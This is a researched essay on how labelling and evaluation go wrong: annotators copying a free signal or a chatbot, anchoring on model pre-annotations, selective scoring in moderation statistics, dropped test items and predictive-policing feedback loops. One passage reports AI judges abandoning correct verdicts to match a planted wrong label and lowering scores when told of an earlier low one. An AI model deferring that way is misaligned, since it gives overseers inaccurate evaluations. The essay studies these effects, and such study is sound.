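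2. Everyone can also see something for free. A glance at an essay reveals its length, its formatting and some of its grammatical mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, this free signal is the same for everyone and unrelated to quality.
3. The payment depends only on what people report. The manager does not know in advance how either signal behaves statistically, and so cannot recognise which of them the annotators are reporting.

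Take any such payment scheme and two kinds of signal, A and B, that people would be willing to report honestly under it, where reporting A earns everyone at least as much as reporting B. Suppose a task where the signal annotators can get without careful reading has the statistics of A, and the signal they get from careful reading has the statistics of B. If they all report the first signal, they earn at least as much as honest readers and save the effort, so every one of them is better off not reading. This holds even if no kind of signal pays better than any other, because the two signals could have identical statistics.

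The scheme that subtracts chance matches removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not for following a shared rule whose answer varies from item to item. If half the comments are abusive and annotators judge them correctly 80% of the time, those who read honestly earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 18 cents per comment, or 13 cents after subtracting 5 cents for effort. If everyone instead marks a comment abusive when it contains a swear word, and half the comments do, they each earn 1.00 − 0.50 = 50 cents per comment for no effort.

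The theorem proves only that every scheme of this kind fails on at least one task. It also compares what annotators earn in different equilibria but doesn't predict which one they will reach. Strangers on a crowdsourcing platform may struggle to coordinate on an arbitrary rule, though an obvious cue such as a swear word makes this much easier because people can settle on it without talking. In several experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, participants reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

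### Paying for matches with trusted labels

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose comparing annotators with a trusted evaluator instead of with each other. For a random share of items, the manager obtains a label from the evaluator, such as a teaching assistant for essays, and pays the annotator according to whether the two labels match. The annotator receives a fixed amount for all other items. They had built a grading system of this kind and reported that it worked well over three years in a large class.

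Under this scheme, careful and honest work is each annotator's best choice whatever the others do, provided the manager checks enough items. Peer prediction offers a weaker guarantee, since honesty is the best choice there only if others are honest too.

Gao and colleagues prove that a mixture, with trusted labels for some items and peer comparison for the rest, often needs at least as many trusted labels as the fixed payment does, even though it uses more information. This holds if, were reading effortless and the manager checked nothing, reporting the free signal would still be an equilibrium and would pay annotators better than honest reading.

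Suppose readers are 85% accurate, reading costs them 5 cents per item, and matching a trusted label or a colleague's label pays $1. Everyone can also see a cue unrelated to the right answer. If unchecked items earn fixed pay, the manager has to check about 14% of all items to make reading worthwhile. If pay for unchecked items depends on peer comparison, the manager has to check about 50% before everyone earns more by reading honestly than by following the cue. Even then, a single reader whose colleagues all follow the cue would lose money by reading, because she would give up guaranteed matches with them. Reading would pay for her only if the manager checked about 65%. The manager needs more trusted labels under peer comparison because it rewards annotators for following the cue together.

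Gao and colleagues found that, under fairly mild assumptions about the free signal and the payments, every scheme they knew of that met their definition also satisfied the condition. The condition can fail if honest readers match each other more often than people using even the best available shortcut. Suppose readers are 95% accurate, while two people using the best shortcut match only 70% of the time. Paying for matches above chance then favours reading even if there are no trusted labels, while the fixed-pay scheme still requires checking 11% of items. However, Gao and colleagues point out that annotators can turn almost any text into a perfectly shared signal by some arbitrary calculation. For instance, they could mark a comment abusive whenever it has an odd number of words. It is unclear whether real annotators would do this.

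An alternative by de Alfaro and others arranges students in layers. Trusted graders check the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn rewards through peer comparison. This makes honest grading the only equilibrium and requires few trusted labels, but every student has to know which layer they are in.

### How many items to check

For an annotator who has to choose between reading an item and using a shortcut, effort pays if

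check rate × bonus × accuracy gained ≥ cost of effort

"Accuracy gained" is how much more accurate the annotator is when reading than when using the best alternative that takes no effort. With a $1 bonus for matching a trusted label and a 5-cent cost of effort, an annotator who is right 85% of the time when reading must be checked at the following rates.

| Free alternative | Its accuracy | Accuracy gained by reading | Share of items to check |
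|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 35 points | 14% |
| A keyword rule | 70% | 15 points | 33% |
| A chatbot | 80% | 5 points | 100% |
| A better chatbot | 90% | None | No rate is high enough |

If the manager has to check every item, a trusted label already exists for every item and there is no reason to hire annotators.

A larger bonus reduces the number of checks needed. With a $10 bonus, the manager would need to check only 1.4% of items against guessing and 10% against the chatbot that is right 80% of the time. The expected bonus payment stays at about 12 cents per item against guessing and 85 cents against the chatbot, because the bonus is ten times as large but the annotator receives it a tenth as often. An easy shortcut that is nearly as good as reading therefore makes honest work about seven times as expensive to reward. Rare, large bonuses also make pay depend more on chance. Gao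 and colleagues assume that annotators don't mind risk and that the manager doesn't care how much the rewards add up to, which makes sense for grades or points but less so for wages.

The 5-cent cost is also optimistic. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, the median wage was $15 an hour. At that rate, 5 cents pays for 12 seconds of work. If workers are paid by the item and an item takes three minutes to read, reading it costs them 75 cents' worth of time. A $1 bonus would never make reading worthwhile, because the 35-point gain is worth at most 35 cents. The manager would have to offer at least $2.14 and check every item.

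Hourly pay removes this problem only if people can take as long as they need. More than half of the surveyed workers who received an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. In addition, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. Poor training also makes incentives more expensive, because effort improves accuracy less. If an untrained annotator is right 60% of the time when reading, compared with 50% when guessing, the check rate needed at the original prices rises from 14% to 50%.

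Many projects use gold items for these checks, since the trusted answers already exist and the manager can show the same item to many annotators. Gold items create the right incentive only if annotators cannot tell them from ordinary items, because otherwise people will read the gold items and guess the rest. Reusing an item saves money but makes it easier to recognise. Gold items also need to resemble the rest of the material. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed this, because unrepresentative gold items consistently miss certain problems. For example, if all the gold comments contain obvious insults, an annotator can earn every bonus by looking for swear words.

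### When the shortcut is a chatbot

A chatbot's answer is very close to the signal Gao and colleagues had in mind, one that annotators can get without effort. Those who paste the same item into the same chatbot will often get the same answer, so they coordinate without having met. Unlike an essay's length, the answer is also fairly accurate. That accuracy makes the incentive problem worse because annotators gain so little by reading the item themselves.

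Some annotators use chatbots for this work. The technology news site 404 Media spoke to three contractors who help improve OpenAI's models, some of whose projects involve more than ten thousand people. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that two of the three said employers had dismissed people for using AI. One of the contractors admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

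Contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast completion. An internal document forbids them to use GPTZero or any other AI detection tool because such tools "are not reliable". It also tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions, since that would help people avoid detection. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it removes experts immediately once it confirms misuse. It did not say what these tools are or how well they work. They don't necessarily conflict with the ban, which applies to individual reviewers.

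New Scientist investigated the same practice in July 2026 and found that many people paid to train advanced models use chatbots for their tasks, in breach of company rules, according to Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*. People in a forum thread started by the user Infrapink quote an article about such workers without naming the publication, so its details are harder to verify. In the quoted text, a worker called Alice says she tells chatbots to avoid telltale signs such as frequent dashes, and that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught. Another, called Bob, says he secretly used AI at a training platform called Outlier before he was promoted and put in charge of catching others. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that a monitoring program took at random intervals. He says management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban.

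Most of these methods depend on written text or a view of the worker's screen. When an annotator only clicks the better of two answers, there is no wording to examine, and the main remaining clue is speed, which anyone can fake by waiting.

Gold items catch annotators who guess much more easily than those who use a chatbot. Suppose a manager is willing to flag 5% of honest readers by mistake and wants to catch 80% of the people who don't read. If honest readers are right 85% of the time, ten gold items per person are enough to catch those who guess. Catching people whose chatbot is right 80% of the time would take about 340 per person. Agreement is even less useful, because annotators who share a chatbot match each other more often than honest readers do, so a filter that removes people who disagree with the others would tend to keep the chatbot users.

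### How common chatbot use is

The number of contractors dismissed for using AI does not show how many use it, because it also depends on how hard the company looks and how well people hide it. If a project dismissed 200 of its 10,000 contractors for using AI, perhaps 2% had used it and reviewers caught them all, or perhaps 40% had and reviewers caught one in twenty. Some of the 200 might also be innocent. Interviews with the three or four contractors who agree to speak to a journalist cannot establish the rate either.

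In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL made an early attempt to estimate how much crowdworkers used AI. They hired 44 people, according to Fudzilla's *People training AI models outsourcing to AI* (2023), and estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. This is a much better kind of evidence than a count of dismissals, because it estimates use across a whole group and not just among the people an employer caught. But the group was small, and chatbots have improved greatly since then. The figure may be far too low or far too high for contractors in 2026, who have better tools but may also face closer monitoring.

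The harm depends on what the labels are for. If a client wants to know whether a sentence contains a date, and the chatbot is usually right, the client loses little except the money it paid for human work. Gao and colleagues observe that if the free signal matched true quality perfectly, no rate of checking would persuade people to make the effort, and the manager would not want them to. The client loses more when it wants to know which of two answers people prefer. Harvey and colleagues use the term "identity" for cases where a label is unsuitable because of who produced it, and give AI-generated answers to a question about human preferences as their example. Even if a chatbot predicted the majority's choice correctly on most items, the client would have paid for a record of what people prefer and received a model's guesses.

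## Showing annotators a model's answer first

In many projects, a model labels each item before a person sees it, and the person only has to accept or correct the label. Researchers call this pre-annotation. In the copying model, pre-annotation shows every annotator the same cue.

Suppose the comment-labelling company has a model suggest "abusive" or "acceptable" for each comment. Annotators see the suggestion and change it if they disagree. The company sets aside some of the reviewed labels as a test set, then scores the model by how often its labels match them. If the model labels a veiled insult "acceptable" and the annotator doesn't change it, the mistake can enter the test set and count as a correct answer for the model.

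Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards an answer they have already seen. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%. A model's label is more informative than a wheel of fortune, so it often makes sense for annotators to rely on it. The labels get worse only if annotators accept more mistakes than the suggestions help them avoid.

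### Why projects adopted it

The practice spread from the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English with grammatical labels. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes how a program marked each word as a noun, verb and so on, and annotators then corrected its output. The first program mislabeled 7–9% of words and later ones 2–6%. The team also had annotators label some text entirely by hand for comparison. Correcting the program's output took about half as long and was more accurate, and agreement between annotators was 96.5% instead of 92.8%. Treebanks for German, French and Arabic later used the same method.

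The higher agreement is harder to interpret than the time saved, because annotators who correct the same model output start with identical labels.

### Two parsers and three answer keys

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested the method with parsers, which are programs that link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and name the grammatical relation. In "I need help", a parser should link "help" to "need" as its object. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which both the link and the relation match the answer key.

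In the experiment, five MIT students with months of practice at the task worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, Berzak and colleagues randomly assigned the students to five roles. One student labelled the sentence from scratch and a second reviewed those labels. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The fifth later judged the results. Reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a parser.

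This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. Each had gone through one round of review, so they differed mainly in where their original labels came from.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers tie on the human key, but each wins by about four points on the key that began as its own output. A developer comparing them on either of those keys would pick the parser that had done the pre-annotation. Each parser also gains two to three points on the key made from the other's output. The two parsers apparently make some of the same choices, which reviewers accept but people working from scratch don't make.

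Higher scores alone do not prove that the corrected labels are worse. People make mistakes too, and a parser that correctly labels a word the human annotator got wrong loses a point on the human key. To check which labels were better, the fifth student ranked the competing labels wherever the keys differed, without knowing their source. If the keys were equally good, the judges should have preferred the human label about half the time. They preferred it to the corrected Turbo label in 64% of disagreements about links and 62% of those about relations, and to the corrected RBG label in 61% and 58%.

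By the judges' standard, correcting the parser's output made the labels slightly worse and made the parser look much better. The human key and the corrected Turbo key had different links for 444 of about 7,000 words. The judges preferred the human link for 284 of these and the corrected Turbo link for 160, a net loss on nearly 2% of all words. Turbo's score for links alone rose from 87.3% to 91.9%.

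Most of the damage came from labels that only one parser proposed. When a reviewer approved a Turbo label that differed from both RBG's and the human one, judges preferred the human label about 80% of the time. When the two parsers agreed, the preference nearly disappeared for relations (52%) but remained noticeable for links (58%). Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This would keep most of the time saved, since the two parsers agreed on 87% of words, but Berzak and colleagues did not test it. It would work less well with models that share many errors, like those in Kohli's panel.

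Berzak and colleagues also measured how well people agree without any parser's help. Two sets of word labels for 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank's standard test section, each made and reviewed independently, matched 95.7% of the time. Programs had matched the Treebank's own labels more than 97% of the time for over a decade. The programs may have scored higher partly because those labels began as a program's output. But they were also trained on other parts of the Treebank, and could have learned its conventions more thoroughly than the students had.

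### Judgement calls

Large language models have made pre-annotation possible for tasks with no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccination. They could apply any of 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

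One group saw no suggestions. The others saw themes chosen by GPT-4, shown in one of three ways: as a plain list under the text, as the same list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form itself. The crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81–87% with them, depending on how they were shown. With highlighting, GPT-4's overlap with the themes that all five people had chosen also rose from 8% to 38%.

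Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the crowd's labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people had made alone and 0.79 against those made with its list of suggestions. The score of the open model Llama 3.1 likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so its entire increase came from the change in people's labels.

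People who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident about the task and said they understood it better, but they did not work faster. The assisted groups spent 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 54 for people working without suggestions, though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they were probably still reading.

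The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. When people worked alone, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, occurring 4 times. When they saw a plain list of suggestions, it occurred 19 times and tied for second most common.

Experts seem susceptible too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to assign topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already in place. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. On one interview it rose only from 0.60 to 0.69, while on another it rose from 0.37 to 0.84.

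Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions. They averaged 225 words a minute, up from 96 without them. The averages cover only three experts because interruptions spoiled the fourth's timing. One of the three went from 87 words a minute to 330, and another only from 110 to 130.

An earlier stage of the study shows that suggestions can also influence which labels a project uses. Two experts drew up a list of topics without the model's help, and two started from GPT-4's list. The unassisted pair ended up with 27 topics, while the assisted pair ended up with 12, mostly by merging or deleting the model's suggestions. When all four combined their lists, they kept five topics that GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance.

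Both experiments show that people's labels stopped being independent of the model, which makes those labels unsuitable for testing it. They don't show that the labels got worse, because nobody compared the assisted labels with a trusted answer, as the blind judges did in the parser experiment. Such an answer may not exist for a theme like "resilience, connection and hope".

### When the suggestion is wrong

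Medical images come closer to having a right answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and were deliberately shown a wrong AI suggestion in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

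*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. In another 29, they corrected a wrong judgement after seeing the AI's estimate. The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' error rates on wrong suggestions, because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and because the experts made their own estimates first.

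Annotators overlook some mistakes for reasons other than anchoring. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and 77% of numbers copied from the wrong place in the table. When spotting an error required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31%.

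Every group saw suggestions, so it is hard to tell how many errors people missed because they trusted the AI. On one table the suggestion was correct, but people had to understand the rules to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it. So misunderstanding the rules led people to reject a right answer as well as accept wrong ones. People with a favourable view of AI overlooked more errors than sceptics, which is better evidence of misplaced trust. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference.

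### When suggestions help

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), in which 21 German students labelled tweets about the government's pandemic measures as supportive, critical, neutral or unrelated. Seven of the students saw no suggestions, and another seven saw suggestions from a fixed model. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, the unassisted students were right 71% of the time and the assisted ones 91%. Agreement rose as well, from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.78.

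The assisted students corrected many of the model's errors. For example, they changed 99 suggestions from "neutral" to "unrelated", often because a word like "measures" had triggered the wrong label for a tweet about something else. They accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so there was no sign that they were becoming less critical.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the 60 test tweets came from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets that the researchers had used to build the model. The model's suggestions were right on 97% of the test tweets but only 68% of tweets held back from training. A student who accepted every suggestion would have beaten the assisted group's score of 91%. The experiment shows that very good suggestions help untrained people and that the students still exercised their own judgement, but not whether suggestions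 that are right 68% of the time would make their labels better or worse.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, examined a similar problem by scoring the same decisions against two answer keys. Fifty-one high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a model trained on a public collection's labels. Scored against those labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. One radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and could not classify 23 of them as either showing arthritis or not. Scored against their labels for the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main test.

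Most of the original gain came from the 23 borderline images, on which the model's answers had steered students towards the collection's way of classifying. Baltay and colleagues found no evidence that the model and the collection shared a bias in this set. They also cannot say which answer key is better, because the panel's members agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale.

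A more general defence of pre-annotation is that the model may be the better labeller. Crowdworkers sometimes label very badly. In the data behind *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, their agreement on whether texts were consistent was close to chance. If people label that badly on their own, moving towards the model's answers could improve the labels, even on a subjective task. Schroeder and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that researchers would need to be confident that the model's reading is more correct than people's, which is hard to verify.

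Showing annotators a model's answer can make their majority vote less accurate, even when the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on their own, but half the time they copy a model that is right 90% of the time. The accuracy of single labels rises from 80% to 85%, but the accuracy of a majority vote of five falls from 94% to 92%. Measured against that vote, the model would appear to be 96% accurate, six points above its true accuracy.

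*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that a model's consistency can also hide valuable disagreement on subjects such as hate speech. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends checking a model's labels separately for each subjective task, but this requires a gold standard, which is hard to establish for such tasks.

### Asking for a first answer

A project can use a model's suggestions and still keep people's independent answers. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for inferring facts about a speaker from text, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement. The output still helped them find things they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that something did not look vegetarian, which suggested the speaker was vegetarian.

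Hiding the model's answers slows annotators down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's labels for sentiment and emotion on 40 text fragments, then worked without seeing them. Working without the labels took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the team went back to showing them. The small drop suggests that anchoring was weak in this case, but 40 fragments are too few to be sure, and the team did not measure accuracy.

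People still sometimes change their answers after committing to them. The students in the X-ray study always gave their own diagnosis before they saw the model's. They then changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones, according to the public collection's labels. A project that saves both answers can use the revised ones as its labels and still test the model against the first ones.

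### AI judges

The problem remains when another model replaces the human reviewer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges, which are language models that assess other systems' output, on 441 messaging campaigns. People had classified the campaigns as compliant, drifting from their stated purpose or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the campaigns afresh, but only 11.3% when its instructions included the old label and a note that this was a second attempt. Adding the label and note reduced its corrections by 48%.

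Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of the 219 campaigns that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly on its own. When shown the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

They also had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and in one condition told the models that an earlier evaluation had given a low score. Seven of the eight then gave lower scores on average, with drops ranging from 0.03 points for one version of Llama to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

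Telling the judge to ignore earlier results worked only some of the time. The warning cut the average accuracy loss from almost eight percentage points to zero on the campaigns with a planted wrong label, but it did not reduce the effect in a test with numerical scores. Leaving earlier labels and scores out of the judge's instructions is the more direct safeguard.

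## Scoring only the items the system selects

Copying and anchoring damage the labels. But a score can mislead even when every label is correct, if the system being scored chooses which items get a trusted label. For example, a moderation system sends some posts to human reviewers. If the company computes the system's score from only the reviewed posts, the score leaves out the abusive posts the system missed.

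### A rate of 97% and a catch of 5%

Suppose users of a social network publish 20,000 posts that break its rules. A classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, finds and removes 970 of them. Moderators remove another 30 after users report them. The network publishes its "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that it found before anyone reported them, which is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. But the network has removed only 5% of the posts that break its rules, and the rate leaves out the other 19,000.

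The rate can also move in the wrong direction.

| Situation | Removed by classifier | Removed after reports | Proactive rate | Share of violating posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 970 | 30 | 97% | 5% |
| Reporting becomes harder | 970 | 10 | 99% | 4.9% |
| Reporting becomes easier | 970 | 530 | 65% | 7.5% |
| Classifier also removes 1,000 harmless posts | 1,970 | 30 | 98.5% | 5% |

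The network could improve its score by hiding the report button or by removing harmless posts. The removal records are not enough to calculate the last column, which requires an estimate of the total number of violating posts.

### Facebook's figures in 2021

Facebook has published a proactive rate for years. *Proactive rate*, a page by Facebook's parent company, Meta, defines it as in the example and acknowledges that it leaves out violations the company failed to detect. The page also says the rate might fall if user reporting improves.

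Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it finds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Internal documents released in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included researchers' estimate that the company removed less than 5% of all hate speech. The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't contradict each other, but a listener who heard only the first would probably have thought that Facebook removed most hate speech.

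The internal estimates use different units. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the start of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a 2019 note in which a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021 another team estimated this share of views at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes what appears to be the same 2019 note, but the quoted estimate is that the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform, with no mention of views. A share of views can differ greatly from a share of posts, because a few posts attract most of the attention, but all of these estimates are far below 94%.

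Facebook had also made a change like the one in the second row of the table. In 2019, according to Fox Business, it cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its AI look more successful in public statistics than it was. Fox Business does not say that Facebook intended this, and a wish to save reviewers' time could be enough to explain the changes.

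Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, gave the company's reply in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He wrote that the proactive rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97% but "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that people should judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of content views that are views of hate speech, which was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. He added that a count of removals leaves out the suspicious posts that Facebook shows to fewer people because it is not sure enough to remove them.

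Rosen was right that prevalence is the better measure. Meta estimates it by sampling views and having people label the content, as Meta's *Prevalence* explains, so a post can enter the sample even if the company's systems never flagged it. But low prevalence does not show that moderation works well. A network that removed nothing would also have a prevalence of 0.05% if 5 in every 10,000 views happened to be of hate speech. The fall in prevalence is better evidence for Rosen's case than the level, although other factors may have contributed to the fall.

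A year later the proactive rate for hate speech fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. In *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022*, Rosen (2022) attributed this to improved AI that removed fewer posts by mistake, for example because it was better at recognising jokes between friends. Total removals fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million. These figures imply that removals without a prior report fell from about 12.9 million to 9.6 million, while removals after reports rose from about 0.6 million to 1.0 million. Fewer mistakes by the AI would explain the fall but not the rise in removals after reports. The AI may also have missed some real hate speech that users then reported, or users may simply have reported more.

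### What Meta publishes now

In January 2025 Meta decided to wait for a user report before acting on most of the less serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that removals and the proactive rate then fell across a range of policy areas, that mistakes in the United States halved, and that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation.

An Australian royal commission on antisemitism heard in July 2026 that Facebook acted on 5.8 million items for hate in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. Asked for a plausible explanation, Meta's policy director Benjamin Good said he didn't know, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. He agreed that some content may stay up because nobody reports it, but said Meta was monitoring this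 carefully. He said hateful conduct made up roughly 0.02% of content, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*.

The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that removals could not fall by 79% with so little effect on prevalence unless the removed posts would never have been seen or the prevalence figure is missing something. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out that Meta had also rewritten its rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. Posts that no longer break the rules no longer count towards prevalence, which could also help explain the small effect. Some of the earlier removals were mistakes, but Meta's estimate of one or two in ten is much too low to explain the drop.

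The internal estimates from 2021 suggest another explanation. If removals had been preventing only 5% of the views of hate speech and Meta had then stopped them altogether, prevalence would have risen from 0.020% to about 0.021%, too little to show in a figure published to the nearest hundredth of a percent. This would reconcile the two figures, but it would also mean that the earlier removals had done little.

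The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before Meta's change to 78,000 in the six months after it, according to ASIS International. A Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). Both could be true, because comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. The political situation also changed between the two periods, so we can't tell from the count how much of the increase came from Meta's decision.

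Meta has since added a score called precision, the share of the content it acted on that actually broke its rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of the year. The company in the last row of the table would score only 50%, because half of its removals were mistakes. But Meta's *Precision* explains that the estimate comes from samples of content Meta has acted on, so violations it misses can't lower the score. A company can usually raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases.

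For hateful conduct, Meta still publishes prevalence, the number of items it acted on and the proactive rate. None of these measures the share of hateful posts that it removes. Prevalence comes closest to capturing the posts Meta misses, but it depends on how people label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Meta also announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same posts as the AI that removes content, prevalence will leave them out too.

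### Dropping contested test items

Teams that build test sets also choose which items count. Suppose a test set has 800 clear items and 200 contested items, on which annotators disagreed. A model that gets 97% of the clear items and 60% of the contested items right scores 776 + 120 = 896 out of 1,000, or 89.6%. If the team discards the contested items because their labels seem unreliable, measured accuracy rises to 97% without any change to the model. Agreement between annotators also rises, because the items they disagreed on are gone.

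Dropping items can also change which model looks better.

| | Clear items (800) | Contested items (200) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 60% | 89.6% |
| Model B | 95% | 75% | 91.0% |

Model B makes fewer mistakes overall, but a developer who sees only the results on clear items will choose Model A. That is the wrong choice if a fifth of the comments the model is used on are as difficult as the contested ones.

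Dropping some items is reasonable. If nobody has the context needed to classify a comment, a developer learns nothing from marking a model wrong on it. A contested item's label may also be wrong, in which case the 60% understates how good the model is. But annotators disagree about hard items as well as impossible ones, so a rule that discards every item with a small majority removes both.

A team that drops items can at least publish how many it dropped, so that readers can work out the limits on accuracy for the full set. If the model is 97% accurate on the 80% of items that remain, its accuracy on the full set must lie between 77.6%, if it got every dropped item wrong, and 97.6%, if it got them all right. This range narrows only if someone labels some of the dropped items more carefully.

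The effect can be large. In the X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, unassisted students scored 18 percentage points higher on the images that the expert panel could classify than on the full set, though part of that gap may come from the different answer keys.

### When patrols produce the crime records

Scoring only the items the system selects does more harm when the system also learns from them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers mostly discover crime where they patrol, so the software's decisions influence the records it learns from.

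The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area to receive patrols in proportion to its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols should end up evenly divided, but nothing in the process moves them toward an even split. A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls, so an accident of old record-keeping can affect patrols permanently. With 60 old records for A and 40 for B, A's long-run share averages 60% and usually lands between 50% and 70%. With one record each, every split is equally likely.

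If the crime rates differ even slightly, the process runs away. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

0.10 n_A / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

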